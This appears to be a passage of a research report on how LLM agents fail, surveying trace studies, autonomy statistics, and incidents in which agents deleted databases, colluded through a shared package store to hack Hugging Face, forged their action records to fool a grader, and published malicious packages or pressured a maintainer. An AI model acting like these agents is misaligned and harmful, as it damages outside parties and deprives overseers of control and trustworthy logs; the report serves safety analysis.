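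An execution trace records what the agents wrote and did during a run, so researchers can use it to find failures that nobody reported. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven systems in which several agents work together on programming, mathematics or general tasks. The systems' failure rates in their tests ranged from 41% to 87%.

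Six experts read the first 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and listed 14 failure modes. Three of them then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts' labels, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

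| Category | Share of failures | Commonest modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

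These percentages are shares of all the failures o1 labelled, so agents did not necessarily repeat steps in 15.7% of runs. The ranking is also uncertain. A diagram in the same paper, apparently from an earlier stage of the work, puts disobeying the task first at 15.2% and repeated steps at 11.5%. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled the main problem in each trace using four broader categories derived from Cemri's list, and their agreement was only 0.62.

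Repeated steps may not even cause the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Trying something again can be a reasonable way to explore. (Several of the overall frequencies in that paper match Cemri's exactly, so they are probably copied and do not count as a second measurement.)

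Failures of checking are more worrying for safety engineers. In one trace, agents wrote a chess program and approved it because the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. An agent that approves a switching plan because the solver accepted its format would make a similar mistake. When Cemri and colleagues gave this system a check against the overall goal, its task success improved by 15.6%. Most of the models in their study date from 2024, but *Ask Your Advisor* (October 2026) found that failures of checking were still common in software repair tasks. It also found that agents often ignored a stronger model's advice if something outside the agent decided when to consult that model.

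### Why the two records disagree

The two studies differ mostly because their records were produced in different ways. Cemri and colleagues could only collect traces from systems that already ran, so their data could not include packages that would not install. Their tasks also had a known goal, so a wrong answer counted as a failure even if the run ended normally. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that most failures were silent in this way, with no error message. By contrast, at least 72% of the labelled symptoms in Shah and colleagues' sample belong to five categories in which the software typically stops or reports an error.

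The two studies also categorise failures differently. In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, a supervising agent told another to log in to a phone application with an email address. The second agent had read documentation saying the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information. A developer might report the same failure as the software accepting a username in the wrong format, which Shah and colleagues would probably have counted as a schema mismatch. A format check would prevent the failure whichever label is used.

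Traces can also contain many faults of the kinds most common in bug reports. *MASLab* (2025) examined the error logs of one multi-agent system running on a small model, Qwen2.5-14B. Output in the wrong format accounted for 22% of its failures on one set of questions and more than half on two others. The researchers chose this system because its results were unusual, so the percentages are not typical. They do show that the most common failure can depend on the model and the task, as well as on the type of record examined.

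An engineer cannot decide from either ranking what to fix first. Bug reports are better for finding software to repair before an agent goes into service, while traces are better for finding what may go wrong without an alarm once it runs. Both can miss faults that appear only in operation. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) studied whether routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns break the conditions that agent software needs. For example, an agent that has behaved correctly all day could lose its memory of a repair crew when it restarts in the evening.

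### How much people let agents do

The consequences of a failure depend on how much authority the agent has. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. The survey included 86 practitioners whose agents were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most about ten and 47% said fewer than five. By the pⁿ formula, an agent that is 99% accurate per step completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time.

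Many of the teams also restrict what their agents can access. One agent investigates faults in computer systems but can only write a report for an engineer. Others work in a sandbox, where software checks their changes before they reach the live system. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used a workflow with steps fixed in advance, and the only one that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to check the result.

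Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. With 60 answers, sampling error alone means the true share behind the 68% could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%, and the researchers recruited respondents largely through their networks and events. The study also concentrates on agents that reached users, so it is less likely to include teams that gave their agents too much freedom and had to abandon them.

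Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. It estimates that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had some human involvement, and only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure for human involvement is an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

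Even if only 0.8% of its tool calls were irreversible, an agent making 50 calls an hour would take an irreversible action about every two and a half hours. The sample consists of calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits hundreds of files contributes far more calls than an agent that sends a single command. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version.

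Human involvement was lower on harder tasks, at 67% of calls for the most complex and 87% for the simplest. Anthropic also studied its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Most turns are short, with a median of 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

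Anthropic uses this evidence to argue that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The argument is reasonable for software, and it is partly supported by the weaknesses in human approval that Microsoft's testers exploited. It is much weaker for an agent operating a circuit breaker, because a person may interrupt it too late to protect a repair crew. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result before releasing it.

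### Using the records in a plant

None of these studies measures how agents perform in an industrial control room. The most common fields in the survey by Pan and colleagues were technology, finance and corporate services. Shah and colleagues leave industrial systems to future work. Anthropic's data include a group of tool calls about moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories, but the company cannot tell which of the riskier calls in its data were real and which were simulated.

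The findings about ordinary software faults are the safest to apply to a plant, because it would use many of the same components. Its engineers can pin the version of every package, check the format and range of each value passed between components, and retest the whole system before accepting an update. Shah and colleagues recommend similar measures. These would catch many schema mismatches and much of the dependency drift, but not a well-formatted command to open the wrong breaker.

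A safety record achieved under human oversight is harder to apply to a new setting. If people catch most of an agent's mistakes within ten steps, we can infer little from a lack of serious accidents about what would happen after a hundred steps without human checks. A plant that cites experience from other industries should therefore also copy the conditions behind that experience, including the short runs and restricted access.

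A plant can't calculate its own risk from these percentages either, because no study here counted hours of operation. An operator could first let the agent recommend actions without carrying them out, and record the hours, the tool calls and every recommendation that would have been dangerous. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) shows that such a record can include silent failures, as it draws on 22 published investigations of them in a single working system.

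A record of 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure would support a claim of SIL 1, but one plant would need 34 years to collect that many hours. Thirty-four plants could do it in one year by pooling their records, if they all used the same agent under similar conditions and kept it unchanged for the whole year. Hours from before a new model or a major software update are weaker evidence about the updated system.

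## Incidents with agents, case by case

Several detailed accounts of agents exceeding their limits are now public. In some cases, people relied on a barrier that was not there (a misconfigured boundary). In others, the agent mistook a real system for part of its job (a misread scope), or recognised that an action was off limits and took it anyway (a knowing breach). A misconfigured boundary needs a different remedy from a knowing breach.

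### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent could change the live database as well as the code, with no approval step. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped a database of records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

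No independent party investigated the incident. The public account comes from screenshots that Lemkin posted and the reply of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would keep development databases separate from live ones. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked about an earlier command just generates a plausible answer. So we do not know whether the agent lost track of the freeze or disregarded it. In either case, the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the database accepted the command.

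Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, lost his production database in early 2026 while using Claude Code to set up another website on Amazon's cloud. He described the incident in a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and the file was missing, so Terraform began building duplicates. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates. After the agent got the old file, which described the live platform, it ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed there, deleting the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later.

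This was a case of misread scope. Terraform did what the file specified, much as a power-flow solver can compute accurately for the wrong line. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands. He now reads each plan, runs destructive commands himself, and has switched on the cloud's deletion protection. The backups failed because one command could remove both the data and the copy, a weakness plant engineers will recognise.

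### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model not intended for release. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The agents could run code in isolated containers and install software from an internal package store. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and their instructions stated that any other route to the flag would count as a failure. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, so that it could measure the models' full capability.

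OpenAI published a technical report on the episode on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report concentrates on what the agents did and why, while OpenAI's report also covers the weeks before.

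The incident began in May, when an agent in training could not open a file it needed for its task and left a note in the package store asking whether another agent had a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff decided they did not have to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control over it.

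Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. That is fair for May and June, but in early July OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and started again with an empty copy. However, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant. The tests resumed on 7 July with the same kind of agent and task, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

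ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot yield the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks created a folder in the store and used the folder's name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. About 1,200 eventually took part, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

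The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI did not run. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn how the grader worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared less about solutions, because many were already sure that their task had none.

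On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset designed to extract confidential files from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon agents were running their own code on the servers, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Some acted as coordinators and assigned tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

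The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into a container that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it as a relay. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The attack ended without OpenAI's intervention. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running simultaneously. The investigators never established why. By then or soon after, all the main coordinators were inactive. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, while following up an alarm about agents that had broken into its internal systems.

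### Did the agents know?

Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting, which Hugging Face presumably did not. It shows that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. They joined because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". One agent refused after judging the uploads malicious. The reasoning contradicts a July article in Fortune (2026), which drew on Hugging Face's post-mortem and said that the models had not explicitly been hacking the company and might not have thought of their work as cheating.

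This is the best-documented knowing breach by agents so far, although the agents may have taken some of the requests and assignments they received from each other for legitimate instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the models had learned in training to work with other agents in certain settings. The agents' procedures for restraining each other were also weak. In one exchange, an agent announced a high-stakes step, invited vetoes, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead when none arrived.

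The agents also tampered with the evidence. They wanted the imagined grader to see a legitimate solution, so they developed a way to make the record show one tool call while another ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such a forgery, though all those found were small trials and easy to spot. Investigators therefore can't assume that an agent has left the record of its actions intact.

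The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. They spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too long for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, do most of the reading. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove any non-public information. Formally the review went back to 26 June, but nearly all its material dates from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as that one week. The investigators did not set out to determine how the behaviour arose in training. A reader commenting on the LessWrong edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complains that these terms gave them far less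 access and editorial independence than US transport accident investigators have.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. That is encouraging, but OpenAI devised this test itself after the incident. The July runs also involved tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale even behaviour that is 100 times rarer could still occur.

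### Three companies breached from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The task in each of the six was to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, and they put no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the test machines were online, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

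Three different models went through that open gate and behaved differently once they were outside.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

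Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on the real public registry. It needed an email address to register an account there, and after trying and failing to get a phone number, it found an email provider that did not require one. Early on, it had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if this was the real internet. It later convinced itself that the environment was staged, citing as proof, among other arguments, that the systems' clocks showed 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials obtained from it to get further into that company's systems.

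During an exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it found that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

This last run was the only one in which an agent's own judgement ended an attack. The registry's security systems removed the malicious package. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Anthropic investigated the incidents with Irregular and said it was in talks with METR about an outside review.

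Anthropic argues that all this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. This is convincing for most of each run, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was live. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The most recent of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic rightly treats this as only tentative evidence, since the models faced different situations.

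### Nineteen actions on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

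In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

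In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files directly to people to get them or their coding assistants to run them. The sequence resembles what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's later simulation, except that this agent had real targets.

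The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a sealed environment. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic and ended every run within about an hour of the alarm. They found no resulting harm, but AISI said that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier. AISI investigated the incident itself and planned a review by METR.

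In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Other agents behaved the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed, so the mistake does not explain every case. AISI also cannot say when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Open gates, wrong rooms and climbed fences

The table compares the cases by the barrier, the limits the agent had and what is known of its understanding.

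| Case | Barrier outside the model | Limits in the instructions | What the agent understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None around the live database | Change nothing without permission | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club | None against deletion | Remove the duplicates | Apparently took the live platform for part of the clean-up |
| OpenAI | Present, but agents broke through it | Use only the specified flaw | That the attack was out of scope |
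| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Missing by mistake | None on where to look | That the target was real, and continued |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Missing by mistake | None on where to look | Suspected the truth, then dismissed it |
| Anthropic, research model | Missing by mistake | None on where to look | That the target was real, and stopped |
| AISI | Deliberately open | None on contacting outsiders | Mixed evidence |

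A misconfigured boundary is the easiest of these problems to find, because an engineer can test for it without knowing anything about the agent. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have exposed Anthropic's mistake before the first run. A list of permitted targets helps with a misread scope, and Anthropic thinks such a list would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The list has to be accurate, though, and Grigorev's agent had the wrong one.

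Clearer instructions help less when an agent knowingly breaks a rule. OpenAI's agents understood the rule about the specified flaw well enough to discuss it at length while looking for a way around it. The remaining safeguards are a barrier that holds when the agent tries to get past it and a person who is watching the run and has the authority to stop it. OpenAI had alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and the second led it to repair the store, but neither permanently ended the tests.

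Several labels can also apply to the same incident. Opus 4.7 got out through a misconfigured boundary, misread its scope, and then continued after recognizing that it shouldn't. It broke no explicit rule, because nobody had given it one.

### A fatal crash with partial automation

None of these incidents injured anyone, but an older technology shows how an automated system can kill someone even when a person is supposed to be supervising it. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Autopilot was conventional driver-assistance software, not a language-model agent. It controlled the car's steering and speed to follow the lane markings and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver remained responsible for watching the road.

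The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the carmakers, describes the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020). Autopilot steered out of the lane at a left exit and into the wedge of tarmac between the exit and the main road. With no slower car ahead any more, it accelerated from 62 to about 71 miles per hour, towards the 75 that the driver had set. The collision warning did not sound and the automatic brakes did not engage. The system relied on the driver to make up for these limits.

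The driver did not react. The board concluded that a game running on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, enough time to travel about 170 metres at those speeds. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same spot before.

The car monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and can also take it off for a while before the car issues an alert. This driver's last alert to put his hands on the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier. The board named the weak monitoring as a contributing cause because it let him grow complacent.

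Each of the three failings made the others more dangerous. Autopilot handled most of the road well enough for the driver to stop watching, and the monitor did not alert him in time for the few seconds that Autopilot could not handle. Better performance on ordinary roads might not have helped, because he would have had even less practice taking over. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the board had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether drivers are paying attention. Of the six carmakers that received the recommendations, only Tesla had not formally replied by the 2020 hearing.

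The harm was worse because an earlier crash had flattened the crushable cushion at the end of the barrier, and the highway authority had not yet replaced it. An investigation confined to the car's software would have missed this.

### Plants, grids, fleets and robots

As of early October 2026, there is no publicly documented accident in which a language-model agent caused harm while operating a plant, power grid, vehicle fleet or robot installation. The agents in this section damaged data and broke into computers.

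That absence is only mildly reassuring. Few agents have the authority to operate such equipment, so few have had the chance to cause an accident. An operator may also record a bad switching command as human error if a person approved it, and a company has little reason to publish a near miss. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argued in the trade magazine POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the July breaches as near misses of their own. The comparison holds for the agents he has in mind, which get into a plant from outside. We can learn less from the breaches about an agent that a plant has put in charge of its own breakers.

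### When attackers use the agent

Cases where an agent helps an intruder show how far an agent can get in an industrial network. They provide little evidence about accidents, because the agent is doing what its user wants.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders compromised the office network of a municipal water and drainage utility near Monterrey, Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos examined 350 items from the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models analysed the stolen data. The intruders seem to have had no experience with industrial equipment. Claude helped them find a route towards it and prepare lists of likely passwords. They tried to get in and failed, and Dragos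 found no evidence that they reached the control systems.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes how the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether AI models could attack an isolated laboratory replica of a factory, with hundreds of devices and a robot arm. The models were given only the network ranges they could use, and they achieved all eight goals, the last being to take over and move the arm. One run went from the outer defences to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. People had to approve every physical action, so the test shows that the models could reach the equipment, but not what they would have done to it unsupervised. Two simple local safeguards had some effect. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start.

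Attackers have done physical damage in recent months, disrupting water utilities in at least seven US states and shutting down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

### From one case to a rate

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that engineers cannot assume agents in separate containers will fail independently if the agents share a package store, a log or anything else they can write to.

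These cases are not enough to estimate how often such incidents happen, though. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in twelve. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but they counted different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across all runs in which Claude might have got online, whereas AISI counted attempts in one difficult exercise with the internet open. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many of Anthropic's runs had a working connection and a target out of reach, and what the agents did in those runs.

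The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's earliest case went undetected for about three months and came to light because another company had published its own. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If next year's total is 100, the cause might be worse agents, more agents or more people reading transcripts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reasonably concludes that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

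The settings were unusual too. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told their agents to hack something and had removed the usual filters, and many of the tasks were close to impossible. A plant would not normally do any of that, although an agent with an infeasible schedule is in a somewhat similar position. A team doing a failure mode and effects analysis can use these cases to add a row for agents that communicate through shared storage and score it high for difficulty of detection, but it cannot use them to score frequency.

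## What recurs across the domains, and why

A July 2026 survey by Al-Refai and colleagues compares power grids, vehicles and robots, computing centres, and communication networks, and treats the trustworthiness of agents as "one problem observed from four vantage points". On this view, a grid agent that relies on a wrong phase label and a robot arm that follows a printed note are cases of the same problem, although they look like separate engineering problems. If this is right, engineers could use safeguards from one field in another and pool evidence that no single plant could collect alone. Otherwise, each field has to work out its protections from its own failures.

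### Where a decision becomes an action

In all four fields, the agent's text at some point starts to change something outside the model. The survey compares the fields by where this happens. The last column lists example errors from earlier sections.

| Field | Boundary | What crosses it | Timescale in the survey | An error that could cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Solver to grid | A plan that the solver found feasible | Seconds | A correct calculation for the wrong line |
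| Vehicles, robots and drones | Planner to actuator | A route or a speed | Milliseconds | A path through a glass door |
| Computing centres | Detection to recovery | A diagnosis and a repair | Up to hours | Removal of a healthy server |
| Communication networks | Intent to configuration | An operator's sentence, turned into settings | None given | A "hospital" group without its clinics |

Al-Refai and colleagues argue that how much protection a system needs depends on the consequences of crossing the boundary rather than on the model's design. That seems right, but the field alone does not determine where the boundary lies. GAIA only advises, so its output takes effect when a dispatcher reads and believes it, with no solver in between.

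The last check before each boundary tests the command against a formal rule. A solver applies the laws of circuits, a speed filter compares speed with distance, a compiler makes sure the network can execute the settings, and a checksum shows whether a file has changed. None of these rules accounts for what the operator wanted, so in any of the four fields a command can pass the check and still defeat the purpose of the request.

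### Four shared failures

Al-Refai and colleagues list four failures they consider common to all the fields, one of which is the unsafe translation of reasoning into action. Solvers and filters reduce the mismatch between a plan and its execution but don't eliminate it, and researchers rarely test the translation step against an adversary.

Communication networks have a version of this problem that the other fields lack. Some experimental systems, such as DeepSC, transmit the meaning of a message instead of its exact bits, which helps on a noisy channel. The receiver might turn "keep breaker 4 open until six" into "open breaker 4 at six". A similarity score could count this as a success because the sentences are so alike, even though the line would be live for a crew working on it at five.

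The survey also finds that evidence on how agents perform in rare or hostile conditions is weak in other fields as well as in power grids. None of the fields has systematically mapped the conditions in which its agents become unreliable. This matters because good performance in favorable conditions may not hold in worse ones. On the drone benchmark α³-Bench, Al-Refai and colleagues report that the best models scored well on missions in good conditions, but their performance could fall by 30% to 40% when the simulated radio link was poor.

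All four fields also share the problem of incomplete records, such as a log that omits who approved a command. The vehicle field is ahead because a United Nations regulation (R155) and an industry standard (ISO/SAE 21434) require traceable cybersecurity for vehicle software. The other three fields have no equivalent for agents. But the vehicle rules don't specify how to reconstruct how an agent got from a camera image to a motor command.

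The last failure on the list is an attack surface that grows with every added tool, memory and link between agents. Al-Refai and colleagues call this a structural tension because the tools that ground an agent's answers also give an attacker more ways into the system.

### Four recurring designs

The survey finds four designs in use across the fields: grounded execution, modular roles, recovery loops and bounded autonomy. In grounded execution, the model chooses the steps and a trusted component does the calculation or enforces the limit. Modular roles divide the work so that a fault stays local and is easier to find. Recovery loops detect and correct errors. One method pairs every action with its reversal in advance, so the log stores "open switch 14" next to "close switch 14" and software can undo the actions by working backwards through it.

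Two of these categories combine safeguards that fail in different ways. Al-Refai and colleagues count both the power-flow solver and the robot's speed filter as grounded execution. But a solver computes a result for whatever problem the agent gives it, even the wrong one, while a speed filter applies its limit regardless of what the agent is trying to do. A grid engineer who reads that grounding works in robotics may expect a solver to give the same protection as a filter. Recovery loops include both rollback, which repairs a state after something has gone wrong, and the Simplex switch, which takes over beforehand, so only the switch can protect someone in the robot's path.

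### Testing the claim of recurrence

Part of the survey's case is a table that rates more than 40 works on safety, robustness, interpretability, auditability and security. Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that, apart from dedicated tests, no system is strong in more than two or three of these. The ratings are their own judgement, and the table defines them only as strong, partial, or weak or missing support. The ratings also seem to mix whether a work studies a property with whether a system has it. SlowPerception, the attack that delays a car's perception, is rated as strong support for both robustness and security, which makes sense only if the rating describes what the work studies.

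Only three of the eight patterns have references from all four domains: the weak evidence for rare conditions, the growing attack surface and bounded autonomy. Al-Refai and colleagues describe unsafe translation as the most critical point of failure in every domain and say the gap in the records is the same in every domain, but they cite nothing from computing centres for either claim. In their chapter on computing centres, they name two failures, faulty hardware and slow access to memory, and neither has much to do with an agent's judgement.

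Many of the cited works are also older than the agents this report discusses. Of the eleven works cited in the chapter on computing centres, eight appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the oldest dates from 1984. A 2005 paper on self-healing systems, for example, cannot have meant language models by "agents".

Al-Refai and colleagues consider bounded autonomy their strongest cross-domain evidence because four unrelated engineering communities arrived at it independently. They cite twelve works for it, six of which predate ChatGPT. Those six show that engineers were limiting automatic systems long before language models existed, which is a good reason to take the principle seriously. But they are not evidence that unrestricted agents fail, because hardly anyone has tried them in these fields.

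The list of failures depends partly on how the survey presents them. Its introduction also lists four recurring gaps, but a different four, including inadequate human oversight, which is missing from the later list.

Evidence from language models alone supports some of the four failures better than others. It supports unsafe translation in power grids and robots, where controlled tests produced unsafe approvals based on wrong records and bad commands based on printed signs. In communication networks, the evidence is mostly plausible examples, and in computing centres, unsafe translation is still a guess. Evidence about rare conditions is weak in every domain, but this is a limitation of the research rather than of the agents, and it would be true of almost any young technology.

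Incomplete records are a weakness of agent software in general. Partnership on AI found that such software does not consistently produce the records companies need, and OpenAI's agents forged some of their records. The growing attack surface is well established for office agents, coding agents and robots that read signs. For power grids, it is largely inferred from the design, since the survey reports that systematic security tests of grid agents are mostly missing.

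Of the designs, grounded execution has the best direct support, because solvers removed arithmetic errors in the grid tests. Bounded autonomy is sound engineering practice but lacks measured results. The evidence for modular roles and recovery loops is good in conventional systems but limited for language models.

### Free-form output and strict interfaces

Failures that recur across domains may not share a cause. One explanation for the recurrence is that a language model writes free-form text, while a motor controller accepts only a number in a fixed unit and range, so something has to convert one into the other. Shah and colleagues found that mismatched data formats were the most common root cause in their sample of agent software faults. Al-Refai and colleagues add that communication protocols with fixed fields mainly constrain a message's form and do little to ensure that its content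 is true.

The fault data support this explanation less than they seem to, because a format mismatch can occur without a model. For example, the missing values in MindsDB caused a problem between two ordinary software components. Strict formats also cannot stop a well-formed command that names the wrong line.

An experiment could settle how much the mismatch contributes to unsafe actions. It would give the same agent two sets of tools, one that accepts free text and one that accepts only typed values, and count the unsafe actions with each. If the counts were similar, the mismatch would not be the main cause.

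### Authority that outgrows its checks

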